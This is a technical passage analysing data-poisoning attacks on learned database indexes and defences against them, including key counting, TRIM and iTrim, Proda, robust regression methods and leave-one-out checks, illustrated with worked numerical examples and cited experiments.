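Between these extremes, an attacker can crowd a whole region without packing it solid. Suppose that 1,000 legitimate keys are evenly spaced over 100,000 numbers, so that a line fits them perfectly, and that the attacker adds 100 keys centred a fifth of the way along. The MSE then depends on the width of the region:

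| Placement of the 100 poisoned keys | Keys in the region compared with before | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One solid block | far more | about 830 |
| Spread evenly over 10,000 numbers | 2 times | about 670 |
| Spread evenly over 20,000 numbers | 1.5 times | about 530 |

Spreading the poisoned keys over a tenth of the range reduces the damage by only a fifth. However wide the region is, every legitimate key above it still moves up by 100 ranks, and those below it don't move. No published experiment has measured this trade-off for a single line, and it may be less favourable to the attacker in a PGM-index, which can start a new line partway through the region.

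The crowded region is harder to find than a solid block. If the legitimate keys fall at random, a stretch of 1,000 numbers contains 10 of them on average, and the attack that covers 10,000 numbers raises this average to 20 within the region it covers. But even without poisoning, about a third of data sets have 20 or more keys in at least one of the range's 100 such stretches. The excess becomes clear only when the builder counts over the full 10,000 numbers and finds about 200 keys where 100 would be normal. The builder therefore has to know how many keys are normal there, and real data often have regions that are naturally twice as dense as others.

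Attackers who can keep adding keys to a working index may not need to concentrate them. Jue attacked ALEX with batches of keys drawn at random from the whole range and, separately, with keys placed using knowledge of the index's internal structure. Both attacks slowed lookups, with times peaking at 2.7 to 2.8 times normal. By the end, the random keys often did at least as much damage as the others. A density check on the values would detect little unusual about keys scattered this way.

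### Counting keys

Counting keys takes the least work of any check, but it reveals little unless the builder knows how many to expect. Sato and colleagues raised the MSE up to tenfold with 4% poison, which would be only 40 keys in a set of 1,000. If legitimate keys arrive independently, the size of a set that averages 1,000 keys typically varies by about 32 in either direction, so 40 extra would hardly stand out. For a set that averages a million keys, the typical variation is only about 0.1%, so an extra 4% would be obvious to a builder with an exact forecast, but builders rarely have one for a growing database.

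A builder could also count the keys assigned to each small line of an RMI. Kornaropoulos and colleagues anticipated this and limited the number of poisoned keys their attack gives to any one line. The cap is

t = α × (φ × n / N),

where φ is the poisoning rate, n is the number of legitimate keys, N is the number of lines, and α is 2 or 3. With a million keys, 1,000 lines and a rate of 10%, an even split would give each line 100 poisoned keys, and the cap allows 200 or 300.

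The attack begins with the even split. It then makes the exchange between two neighbouring lines that raises the average error most. Each exchange moves a poisoned key from one line to the other and a legitimate key at their boundary in the opposite direction. The attack repeats this until the gain becomes negligible, without letting any line exceed the cap.

Every exchange replaces one key with another, so all the lines keep the same total number of keys. Counting keys per line therefore can't reveal the attack, however unevenly it distributes the poison. The cap also does little to limit the damage, since the researchers saw no significant difference in damage between α = 2 and α = 3. On uniform keys, the attack raised the average MSE of the index by up to 150 times and that of individual lines by up to 1,000 times. On keys from a log-normal distribution, which is strongly skewed, the increases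 were up to 300 and 3,000 times.

Counting keys within fixed intervals of values works better, because the attacker can't move a legitimate key to a different value. If an interval normally holds 1,000 keys, 200 extra are about six times the typical chance variation. If it normally holds 100, a cap of α = 2 allows 20 extra, which is only twice the typical variation. One of the indexes that Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked had 100,000 lines with 100 keys each. Among that many intervals, more than 2,000 would hold at least 20 extra keys by chance alone.

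For a PGM-index, the number of lines is often a better warning sign than the number of keys. In the experiments by Sato and colleagues, 1% poison raised the number of lines on YCSB from 663 to about 10,300. Adding 10% more keys at random roughly doubled the size of that index and enlarged the indexes on the other five real data sets by at most 2%. A sudden jump in the number of lines is therefore hard to explain by random growth alone, though it doesn't identify the keys responsible. The signal is weaker on four of the six real data sets, where 1% poison raised the number of lines by only 8% to 25%.

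## Discarding the points that fit worst

The checks so far use only the key values. A builder can also fit a line, discard the points with the largest residuals and fit the line again, which statisticians call trimming. But the bad points distort the first line, which makes them harder to recognise. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, therefore alternates between fitting the line and choosing which points to leave out. It did very well in their tests on ordinary regression. On keys, it is likely to discard the wrong points, because poisoned points often fit the line better than legitimate ones.

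### How TRIM works

The builder gives TRIM all N points and an estimate p of how many are poisoned. TRIM then looks for the n = N − p points that a line fits best. Trying every set of n points would take far too long, so it uses a shortcut:

1. Choose n points at random and fit a line to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all N points from that line.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals, ignoring signs, and fit a new line to them.
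4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing. The loss is the MSE of the kept points, plus a penalty term in some models.

Step 2 covers every point, including those left out in the previous round, so a point that TRIM discards early can return later.

TRIM works on the earlier example of ordinary regression, in which the attacker adds a point with input 39 and output 1. Suppose the random start leaves out the legitimate point with input 39 and output 7, so the first line is fitted to the poisoned point and the other six legitimate points. The poisoned point still has the largest residual, −3.25, compared with 2.75 for the point left out. TRIM swaps the two and fits the second line to exactly the seven legitimate points, with an MSE of 0.128. The poisoned point's residual is now −5.60, so it stays out. The other seven possible starts lead to the same result.

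### What the guarantee covers

TRIM always stops. For a given line, choosing the points with the smallest residuals can't raise the loss, and neither can refitting the line to those points. There are only finitely many sets of n points, so the loss must eventually stop falling. In the experiments, TRIM stopped within a few dozen rounds.

The set it stops at may not be the best one. TRIM can settle on points that another round wouldn't change, even though a different set would fit better. Jagielski and colleagues proved their accuracy guarantee only for the best possible set, called the global optimum, which no efficient method is sure to find. For a model without a penalty term, the guarantee is that at least (1 − α) × n of the clean points satisfy

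MSE on those points ≤ (MSE of the clean model) / (1 − α),

where α is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. At α = 20%, the factor is 1.25.

The proof starts from the n clean points, which are one of the sets TRIM could choose, so the best set has a total squared error no larger than theirs. At most α × n of the points in the best set are poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − α) × n clean ones. The squared errors of these clean points can't add up to more than the total for the whole set. Averaging that total over (1 − α) × n points instead of n gives the factor of 1/(1 − α).

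The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the poison, which is unusual for a guarantee of this kind. At α = 20%, though, it leaves up to a fifth of the clean points uncovered, and the line could be badly wrong for those. In their experiments, the researchers counted poison as a share of the whole training set, so their top rate of 20% corresponds to α = 25% and a factor of 1.33.

### Tests on medical, loan and house-price data

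Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks and defences on three public data sets. The first covered 5,700 patients, and the model had to predict each patient's warfarin dose. The second came from the lending platform Lending Club, and the model had to predict interest rates. The third contained the sale prices of 1,460 houses. After preparation, the sets had 167, 89 and 275 input variables respectively, all scaled to between 0 and 1.

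The researchers took 1,400 records from each set, used a third of them for training and averaged the results over five runs. Poison made up 4% to 20% of the training data. They reported results mainly for ridge regression and LASSO, two forms of linear regression that penalize large weights.

Their stronger attack, OptP, starts from randomly chosen training points and flips their outputs, so high values become low and low values become high. It then moves each poisoned point in small steps, usually changing both input and output, in whichever direction most increases the refitted model's error on clean data. It stops when further steps make no difference. OptP has several variants, and the researchers used the most damaging one for each model and data set.

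The second attack, StatP, needs much less information. It draws points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds every input to 0 or 1, and sets the output to whichever extreme does more harm. It took at most about a tenth of a second, while OptP took five to seven minutes on the house data. StatP was usually weaker than OptP, though in one case it did 11% more damage.

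OptP raised the MSE by up to 155.7 times. The attacks did relatively less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fits poorly even without poison.

The warfarin figures come from OptP at a poisoning rate of 20%. The paper's table lists quantiles, so the average change of 93.49% it reports for 75% of patients is better read as the minimum change for that group. By the same reading, the dose predicted by LASSO changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

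With TRIM, the MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's for every attack, model and data set. For LASSO on the house data, it was 6.42% lower. TRIM took only 0.02 seconds on average. Huber regression, RANSAC and Chen and colleagues' method, which are all robust fitting methods, did much worse in the same tests. So did RONI, which tests how each point affects the model.

The paper's result is less relevant to keys than its term for the poisoned points, "inliers", suggests. The points lie within the range of the data, and StatP starts from the data's mean and covariance. But Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that rounding leaves StatP's points in a few isolated clusters at the extremes. When they added 10% of this poison to a neural network's training data, its MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055,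 because a flexible model can fit both the clusters and the real data.

Such points can pass a range check and still be far from the line that fits the clean data, which is what TRIM is designed to detect. Its success is good evidence that trimming removes poison with large residuals, but not evidence about poison with small residuals.

### Choosing how many points to discard

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number of poisoned points, which a builder would not normally know. To measure how much this matters, Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to the same three data sets and ran TRIM with guesses of the poison rate from 0% to 10%. They used their own attack, Flip, which copies points whose outputs are near one end of the permitted range and moves the copies' outputs to the other end, leaving the inputs unchanged.

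The test error was lowest when the guess was right. A guess that was too low left poison in the data, and one that was too high removed legitimate points, including some that contained information the model needed.

iTrim, a variant of TRIM, estimates the poisoning rate from the data. It runs TRIM with increasingly large guesses of the rate and records the training loss each time. While poison remains, each larger guess removes points with very large errors, and the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss levels off. iTrim stops at the first guess where the loss changes by less than a set threshold. The researchers used 0.001, but thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

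They tested it on 26 data sets and seven kinds of model, including neural networks. With 4% Flip poison and no defence, the MSE of most models doubled. To imitate a cautious builder, they set both TRIM's guess of the poison rate and iTrim's maximum to 14%. Both defences helped, but iTrim consistently did better, especially when the true rate was far below 14%.

In the warfarin test, 2% poison raised the median error across the seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. The 59 contributors to the warfarin data each supplied about 1.7% of it on average, so one dishonest contributor could have added about that much poison.

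iTrim depends on the loss levelling off once the poison is gone, and with keys this may not happen. The next table compares the two versions of the seven-key example. For the poisoned key 12, it treats the ranks 1 to 8 as fixed outputs, as TRIM would.

| Points left out | Lowest possible MSE, poisoned point (39, 1) | Lowest possible MSE, poisoned key 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.219 |
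| 2 | 0.084 | 0.106 |

In ordinary regression, the MSE drops by 2.80 when TRIM leaves out one point and by only another 0.04 when it leaves out a second, so the builder can see that there was one bad point. With keys, leaving out the second point lowers the MSE more than leaving out the first. The two points left out in the last row, 13 and 19, are both legitimate.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) tested trimming against a stronger attack, Nopt. OptP maximises the error on clean points, while Nopt maximises the error on the whole training set, including poisoned points, which is also the aim of an attacker who adds keys to a learned index. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a higher MSE than OptP for every model and data set. The gap was largest on bike-rental data, where ordinary least squares had an MSE of 0.16 under Nopt and 0.04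 under OptP. Part of the increase may come from errors on the poisoned points themselves, so predictions for legitimate points were not necessarily worse.

Their defence, Proda, replaces TRIM's single random start with many small ones. It draws random groups of γ points, fits a line to each group, keeps the n points closest to each line and refits. It then chooses the set with the lowest MSE. The number of groups is

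ln(ε) / ln(1 − (1 − a)^γ),

where a is the poisoned share of the whole set and ε is the accepted chance that every group contains poison, set at 0.00001. With 20% poison and groups of six, 38 groups are enough. With groups of 50, Proda needs about 807,000.

Wen and colleagues argue that Proda is safer because TRIM could in theory go through a huge number of sets before stopping. In practice TRIM was usually much faster, taking an estimated 0.02 seconds compared with 807 seconds for Proda with groups of 50. Both removed most of the effect of Nopt, and TRIM did better than Proda on most data sets when Proda's groups were small.

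The two 2020 papers give conflicting advice about guessing the poisoning rate. Wen and colleagues recommend guessing high, because an overestimate barely changed Proda's MSE or even lowered it, while an underestimate left it above the clean level. Müller and colleagues found that guessing too high makes the model worse. The groups probably disagree because they measured error on different data. Müller's group used separate test data, while Wen's group appears to have used the points that each defence kept. Discarding more of the worst-fitting points generally lowers the error on the rest, whether or not the discarded points were poisoned. On the bike-rental data, Proda's MSE fell to about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean data, which is too low to be a realistic estimate of the model's error on new rentals. The advice from Müller's group is therefore the better guide.

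For ordinary regression, these tests still support trimming against poison that lies far from the regression line, if the builder can estimate the poisoning rate or uses a method like iTrim. But the tests date from 2018 to 2020, and none of the three groups tested an attacker who chose points to get past TRIM.

### What TRIM does to keys

In the example with the poisoned key 12, TRIM has eight keys and must leave out one. If it treats the ranks 1 to 8 as fixed, its choices are as follows:

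| Key left out | Residual from the line through all eight | MSE of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.327 |
| 11 | −0.83 | 0.219 |
| 12 (poisoned) | −0.004 | 0.341 |
| 13 | +0.82 | 0.225 |
| 19 | +0.76 | 0.246 |
| 32 | −0.52 | 0.290 |
| 36 | −0.23 | 0.330 |
| 39 | +0.24 | 0.327 |

The poisoned key has the smallest residual, and leaving it out gives the worst result of all eight choices. Key 11, which is legitimate, has the largest residual, and leaving it out gives the best result.

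From six of the eight possible starts, TRIM ends by discarding 11. If it starts without 13 or 19, it ends by discarding 13, which leaves a set with a slightly higher MSE that it can't improve on. It never ends by discarding 12. Even if it starts without 12, the first round brings 12 back and discards 11 instead. A more thorough search wouldn't help, because the set with the lowest MSE contains the poisoned key. Proda looks for the same set, so it has the same problem.

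The guarantee still holds here but is of little use. Its proof compares TRIM's result with the clean points as they appear in the data, where the poisoned key has already raised the ranks of five of them. At those ranks, the best line through the seven legitimate keys has an MSE of 0.341 instead of 0.128. With one poisoned key and seven legitimate ones, the guarantee allows an MSE as high as 7/6 × 0.341 = 0.398 on six of the legitimate keys, which is higher than the 0.298 the builder had before trimming.

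If the builder deletes key 11 from the array and recalculates the ranks, the keys 2, 12, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39 take ranks 1 to 7. The refitted line has an MSE of 0.147, which is half the poisoned value and close to the original 0.128. However, the poisoned key is still in the array, and users can no longer find the legitimate record for key 11. A builder who watches only the MSE would think that the filter had worked. Repeating the step would remove key 32, which is also legitimate.

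Sato and colleagues found that the strongest two-key attack on the same data adds 37 and 38. If TRIM starts with the line fitted to all nine keys and has to leave out two, it discards 39 and 32, both legitimate, and then stops. Deleting them and recalculating the ranks lowers the MSE from 0.602 to 0.284, still more than twice its value before the attack.

The earlier case of 1,000 evenly spaced keys and a solid block of 100 poisoned keys gives a similar result. The rank jumps by 100 at the block, and the fitted line passes through roughly the middle of the jump. The legitimate keys just below the block are about 51 ranks under the line, and those just above it are about 49 ranks over the line. The ranks of the poisoned keys rise from below the line to above it, so most of these keys are closer to the line than their legitimate neighbours are.

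If TRIM is set to discard 100 keys, it ends up discarding about 93 legitimate keys just below the block and only 7 poisoned ones. This lowers the MSE from about 830 to about 230, because the gap left by the discarded keys partly offsets the jump. The result again looks like progress, but 93% of the poison remains and the builder has lost 9% of the legitimate records.

These calculations support one of Kornaropoulos and colleagues' two objections to using TRIM on keys. They believed, but did not test, that TRIM couldn't remove poisoned keys without also removing many legitimate ones, because poisoned keys gather around legitimate keys.

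Their other objection was that each key's rank depends on all the other keys, so TRIM would have to keep recalculating the ranks as it discarded keys. They expected this to make TRIM extremely inefficient, but they may have overestimated the extra work. Recalculating the ranks once per round takes a single pass over the sorted keys, about as much work as calculating the residuals.

The more serious problem is that TRIM may never stop. Its proof of stopping assumes that the outputs stay fixed, and recalculating the ranks changes them. Suppose each round fits the line to the seven kept keys at ranks 1 to 7, then compares all eight keys with that line at ranks 1 to 8. Even if TRIM starts with exactly the seven legitimate keys, it goes wrong:

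| Round | Key left out | MSE of the kept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 (poisoned) | 0.128 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 39 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.331 |

Putting 12 back for the comparison raises the rank of every larger key by one. Key 19 is then 1.41 ranks from the line and 12 is 0.46 away, so TRIM discards 19 and the MSE more than doubles. From round 4 on, TRIM repeats the same three choices forever, and none of them leaves out 12. Recalculating the ranks another way might avoid the loop, but the original proof wouldn't cover that method.

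No one appears to have published a test of TRIM on poisoned keys since Kornaropoulos and colleagues raised their objections. In April 2026, Jue still listed outlier detection based on each key's influence on the CDF among the defences left untested. A vendor who cites TRIM's results on ordinary regression as evidence that TRIM can clean a set of keys would therefore need to supply a new test that measures the MSE and counts the legitimate keys TRIM deletes.

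## Fitting with methods that tolerate outliers

A builder who can't tell which points are bad can try robust regression, which changes the fitting rule and is meant to produce a line that those points barely affect. Statisticians developed these methods for faulty measurements and recording errors, and the methods often work well in ordinary regression. On keys, they have the same weakness as trimming, because a poisoned key can fit the line better than its neighbours do. Also, even a perfectly recovered clean line predicts the wrong positions while the poisoned keys remain in the array.

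### How the methods limit a bad point

Least squares gives large residuals a lot of weight, since a point 10 units from the line counts 100 times as much as a point 1 unit away. Huber regression squares only the residuals up to a threshold δ and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. The loss for a residual r is

- ½ × r² if |r| ≤ δ
- δ × |r| − ½ × δ² if |r| > δ.

Beyond the threshold, raising or lowering the point's output no longer increases its pull on the line.

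RANSAC (random sample consensus) looks for a line that lies close to many points. It draws a few points at random (two are enough for a line), fits a line to them and counts how many other points lie close to it. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes RANSAC as using a threshold set in advance to decide which points are close and treating every point beyond it as an outlier. After many draws, RANSAC keeps the line with the most points nearby and usually refits it to those points.

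The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. The intercept is then the median of output − slope × input over all the points. A few outlying slopes barely change the median, however extreme they are.

Least trimmed squares (LTS), which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals and ignores the rest. TRIM in effect searches for the LTS line, with h set to the assumed number of clean points.

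Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to push the fitted line beyond any limit. For least squares it is 1/n, because one point is enough. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives the highest value for LTS as

(⌊(n − p) / 2⌋ + 1) / n,

where p is the number of coefficients (two for a line) and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 4/8 for eight points and approaches 50% for large sets. No method whose line shifts and tilts consistently with the data can do better.

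Theil–Sen breaks down when about 29.3% of the points are bad. If a fraction a of the points is bad, about (1 − a)² of the pairs contain no bad point, and the median slope is reliable only while these pairs are the majority. RANSAC has no single breakdown point because its result depends on the threshold and the number of draws.

### Leverage

Huber's loss limits the effect of an extreme output but not of an extreme input. A point whose input is far from the others has leverage, so it can tilt the line with little force, like a weight at the end of a long plank. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, distinguish good leverage points, which follow the pattern of the majority, from bad ones, which don't. They call a point with a normal input and an unusual output a vertical outlier.

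The seven-key example shows the difference when we again treat the ranks 1 to 7 as fixed outputs. The point with input 39 and output 1 is a vertical outlier. Moving its input to 400 turns it into a bad leverage point. The table gives the MSE of each fit on the seven legitimate points, where the clean line has an MSE of 0.128. Huber and RANSAC use a threshold of 0.6, and LTS leaves out one point.

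| Method | Breakdown point | MSE with bad point (39, 1) | MSE with bad point (400, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/n | 1.04 | 4.34 |
| Huber | 1/n if inputs can be extreme | 0.152 | 4.40 |
| RANSAC | depends on the settings | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Theil–Sen | 29.3% | 0.140 | 0.145 |
| LTS | up to 50% | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Huber regression undoes almost all the damage from the first bad point but does slightly worse than least squares on the second. A point's influence on the slope is its capped residual multiplied by the distance of its input from the centre. The second bad point is so far out that its influence can reach 0.6 × 378 = 227, while the seven legitimate points together can offset at most 50. The influences balance only when the line passes within about 0.13 of the bad point, which makes it nearly flat across the other seven.

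Hubert and colleagues warn that the most harmful outliers can pull a model so far "in their direction" that it fits them well and they no longer look like outliers, an effect called masking. One of their examples uses nine measurements of each of 677 metal parts for television sets. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance showed only a few isolated outliers, but distances based on a robust estimate showed that parts 491 to 565 were different from the rest. Engineers at the factory then investigated what had happened.

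### Robust methods against OptP

Jagielski and colleagues tested Huber regression, RANSAC and a method by Chen and colleagues against OptP, their strongest attack on ordinary regression. For Huber, they tried five thresholds and kept the best, and for RANSAC they tried five sizes of random sample.

On house prices, the OptP attack raised the MSE of ridge regression to 60.22 times that of the clean model. Fitting the poisoned data with Huber regression instead raised it by another factor of 3.28, to nearly 200 times the clean value. In the paper's most extreme comparison, Huber's MSE was 1,295 times TRIM's. The attack alone never caused an increase close to that size, so Huber must have made the damage several times worse there too.

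The researchers attribute these failures to poisoned points that resemble the training data. Leverage and masking probably explain Huber's failure better. The most effective poisoned points have extreme inputs, and the house data have 275 input variables in which a point can be unusual. Once the model fits the poisoned points, the legitimate points have the large residuals, so Huber's loss reduces their influence instead of the poison's.

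On the same house-price data, RANSAC cut the MSE from 60.22 to 4.66 times the clean value, but in some other tests it did worse than no defence. One likely reason is that its random samples started at 25 points. If 20% of the data is poisoned, the chance that 25 random points are all clean is 0.8²⁵, or about 1 in 265. Fitting a line with one input takes only two points, and 64% of such pairs would be clean. These results may therefore be a poor guide to how RANSAC would do on a single line.

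Chen's method selects the most influential inputs with a version of the dot product (the sum of products of two lists of numbers) that resists outliers. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, it raised the mean squared error to as much as 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The method assumes that inputs rarely take extreme values, as in a normal distribution, and that they are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The real data sets didn't meet these assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues corrected for differences in scale but not for correlations, which would have required a robust way of inverting a matrix. Their result is a good reason not to use the method on data of this kind, but it doesn't show how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

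### What robust methods do to keys

In the classification by Hubert and colleagues, the poisoned key 12 is a regular observation because neither its input nor its output is extreme. An extreme input would make Huber's method fail, while the other methods could ignore an extreme output.

The next table shows the results of the same methods on the seven legitimate keys plus 12. The MSE again covers only the legitimate keys, using their positions in the poisoned array.

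| Method | Keys it ignores or discounts | MSE on the legitimate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | none | 0.341 |
| Huber, threshold 0.6 | 11, 13 and 19, in part | 0.342 |
| RANSAC, threshold 0.6 | 13 and 19 | 0.423 |
| Theil–Sen | none | 0.374 |
| LTS, leaving out one key | 11 | 0.365 |
| LTS, leaving out three keys | 11, 13 and 19 | 0.367 |

The methods ignore or discount only legitimate keys. Huber gives the poisoned key 12 its full weight and reduces the influence of its neighbours. RANSAC finds a line within 0.6 of six keys, including 12, and drops two keys next to 12 in the array. LTS keeps 12 even when it leaves out three keys, the most it can leave out here without lowering its breakdown point.

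None of the methods could have done much better than least squares, because changing the fitting method can't undo the shift in the legitimate keys' ranks. Even the best possible line through the seven legitimate keys at their new ranks has an MSE of 0.341.

The breakdown point of LTS doesn't guarantee a good fit either, even though one poisoned key among eight is only 12.5% of the data, well below the 50% limit. The definition assumes that the attacker's points leave the others unchanged, but adding the key 12 also changes the ranks of five legitimate keys, so six of the eight points differ from the clean data. The definition also concerns errors that can grow without limit, whereas ranks are bounded, so a method can be far from breakdown and still predict badly enough to slow every lookup.

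Sato and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that Huber regression and RANSAC are poorly suited to keys because the poisoned ones lie inside the range and beside legitimate keys, so they aren't outliers. They didn't test robust fits in their main experiments, so the claim rests on reasoning. The worked example supports it, but at eight keys is too small to show how large the effect is in a real index.

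### Why the clean line predicts the wrong positions

Suppose a better method recovered exactly the line fitted to the seven legitimate keys before the attack. This would be a complete success in ordinary regression, but not in an index, where the line must predict the records' current positions and the poisoned key still occupies a place in the array.

| Legitimate key | Position in the poisoned array | Clean line's prediction | Poisoned fit's prediction |
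|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| 13 | 4 | 2.69 | 3.18 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.59 | 4.24 |
| 32 | 6 | 5.55 | 6.52 |
| 36 | 7 | 6.15 | 7.23 |
| 39 | 8 | 6.60 | 7.76 |

The clean line has an MSE of 0.96 on these keys, almost three times the 0.34 of the ordinary least-squares fit to the poisoned set, so recovering the clean line is worse than doing nothing. These figures are calculated for the worked example, not taken from a published result, but the cause is general. Each poisoned key raises the rank of every legitimate key above it, and the clean line doesn't account for that.

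If the builder also removes the record for 12, the clean line's MSE falls back to 0.128. The builder could instead move the record to a small separate table and search that table whenever the main array doesn't contain the key. Users could then still find a legitimate record flagged by mistake. Recovering the clean line reduces the error only if the builder takes one of these steps.

Both steps require knowing which key to move, and the clean line doesn't show which one it is. Hubert and colleagues describe robust fitting and outlier detection as essentially equivalent problems, since outliers have large residuals from a good robust fit. This equivalence fails with keys. In the poisoned array, keys 19, 39 and 13 have the largest residuals, each more than 1.3 positions from the clean line. The poisoned key is 0.46 positions from the line, closer than half of the keys in the set.

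### Lower error or faster lookups

The choice of method also depends on what the builder wants to minimise. In the earlier set of 1,000 evenly spaced legitimate keys, for example, a solid block of 100 poisoned keys moves the 800 legitimate keys above it up by 100 positions.

Theil–Sen fits the 800 shifted keys exactly, and so does LTS when it keeps only about half of the points. Both treat the 200 keys below the block as outliers. The last column of the table is the average of log₂(1 + error), roughly the number of times an exponential search must double its step to reach the key.

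| Line | Average error | Largest error | MSE | Average doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean line | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 5.3 |
| Least squares on all keys | 25 | 51 | 830 | 4.3 |
| Theil–Sen or LTS | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.3 |

The robust line's MSE is more than twice that of least squares. But the line predicts the positions of four-fifths of the legitimate keys exactly, so an average lookup needs far fewer search steps. It loses this advantage if the index always searches the full range allowed by its largest error, because that error is about twice as large as with least squares. A vendor can make either method look better by reporting only one of these measures.

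This difference may help explain the only published comparison of regression methods on poisoned keys that measures lookups directly. Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022), in *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, generated 1,000 synthetic keys and attacked them with the greedy method at poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. They then compared the average lookup time on the poisoned set with that on the clean one. Their six fitting methods were:

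- simple linear regression, the usual least-squares line
- Theil–Sen
- least absolute deviations (LAD), which minimises the sum of the residuals without squaring them
- LogTE and DLogTE, from work on fitting lines to the logarithm of the error
- a method labelled 2P, which also minimises something other than the squared error.

Lookup times rose sharply with the poisoning rate under simple linear regression but stayed relatively stable under LogTE, DLogTE and 2P, even at high rates. The discussion of the results doesn't single out Theil–Sen or LAD, so it offers little support for the classic robust methods. LAD's breakdown point is also only 1/n, the same as for least squares.

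The poisoned keys were still in the array during these tests, so a different fitting rule can sometimes protect lookup speed without removing any keys. It works by predicting most of the keys' current positions well, not by recovering the line that would fit the legitimate keys alone.

The evidence is limited in two ways. Lookup times averaged over all the poisoning rates were between 30 and 40 nanoseconds for all six methods, so switching methods would have saved only a few nanoseconds per lookup on average. More importantly, Bachfischer and colleagues used an attack that chooses keys to damage a least-squares line. An attacker who knew that the builder used LogTE could choose keys to damage that fit instead. A builder could reasonably test a logarithmic fit, but it might not hold up as well against such an attacker.

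### The cost of replacing simple lines

Kornaropoulos and colleagues considered replacing every line in the index with a more robust model. They warned that the extra time and storage could greatly reduce or even eliminate the index's advantage over traditional indexes. How much extra time and storage the index needs depends on whether the builder changes the fitting method or the model itself.

A robustly fitted line is still a slope and an intercept, so it takes up no more memory than an ordinary one and predicts just as quickly. But building the index takes longer. The simplest version of Theil–Sen computes the slope between every pair of keys, which means 4,950 slopes for a line covering 100 keys and 499,500 for one covering 1,000. An index with 100,000 lines of 100 keys each would need 495 million slopes. Faster algorithms exist, and a builder who rarely rebuilds the index may accept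 the delay.

Jagielski and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of how the methods differ in speed, though their models had many inputs. On the house data, RANSAC took 0.33 seconds on average, Chen's method 0.83 and Huber regression 7.86, compared with 0.02 for TRIM. Huber regression's speed varied a lot between data sets, and it took only 0.37 seconds on the warfarin data.

A richer model, such as a curve or a small neural network, also adds computation to every lookup. Kornaropoulos and colleagues note that each line in an index needs only two or four numbers of 8 bytes each. A cubic curve has four coefficients instead of a line's two, so using cubic curves in the 10,000-line index that Kraska and colleagues tested would double its size to about 0.3 megabytes, still far below the B-tree's 13.11 megabytes. Each model could hold about 170 numbers before the index became as large as the B-tree.

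For modest changes to the model, speed is therefore likely to be a tighter limit than memory. In the same test, a replacement model that added more than 167 nanoseconds to each lookup would have made the learned index slower than the B-tree even on unpoisoned data.

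## Measuring what each point does to the model

Another group of checks measures how the model changes when a point is removed. For keys, the result depends on whether the remaining keys are renumbered. If the builder leaves out the poisoned key 12 but keeps the other ranks unchanged, the fit gets worse, which is why TRIM keeps 12 and discards a legitimate key. If the builder deletes the record and renumbers the rest, the deletion also undoes the shift that 12 caused in their ranks. Key 12 appears the most suspicious only when the check includes this renumbering.

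### Deleting one key at a time

Leave-one-out refitting has three steps:

1. Delete one key and renumber the remaining keys from 1.
2. Fit a new line and record its MSE.
3. Put the key back and repeat with the next one.

The key whose deletion lowers the MSE most is the main suspect. The method needs no clean data, and the builder doesn't have to refit from scratch for each deletion. Deleting a key reduces the sum of key × rank by that key's product plus the sum of all larger keys. For key 12, the sum falls from 963 to 963 − 36 − 139 = 788. The other totals in the closed form are just as easy to update, so one pass over the sorted keys can test them all.

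In the eight-key example, deleting the poisoned key, 12, lowers the MSE from 0.298 to 0.128. Deleting a legitimate key instead lowers it to 0.144 if the key is 13, or to 0.147 if it is 11. Deleting any other key raises it. These figures were calculated for this example and are not published results. No one appears to have published a test of this check on poisoned keys, though it resembles the influence-based detection that Jue left untested.

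The check finds the right part of the key range, but it barely separates the poisoned key from the keys next to it. Deleting 12 leaves 2, 11, 13, 19 and so on, and deleting 13 leaves the same keys with 12 in place of 13. The gap between 0.128 and 0.144 is therefore the effect of moving one key by 1. In a range of billions of numbers, such a move would have almost no effect on the MSE.

The check can also rank a legitimate key above the poisoned one. If the attacker adds 10 instead of 12, the MSE rises to 0.267, about 10% lower than it would be with 12. Deleting 10 brings the MSE back to 0.128, but deleting the legitimate key 11 brings it down to 0.114. The check would therefore pick 11, and the lower MSE would make that choice look correct.

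The builder also needs to decide how large a fall in the MSE is suspicious, because there is always some key whose deletion lowers it the most, even when none are poisoned. Deleting 39 from the original seven unpoisoned keys lowers the MSE from 0.128 to 0.106, a fall of 17%. The 57% fall from deleting 12 is much larger, but seven keys are too few to set a threshold for a real index.

### Formulas that replace refitting

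In ordinary regression, the outputs don't change when a point is left out, and statisticians have formulas that give its effect from a single fit. They use the point's leverage, which for a line fitted to N points is

h = 1/N + (x − mean x)² / Σ(xᵢ − mean x)².

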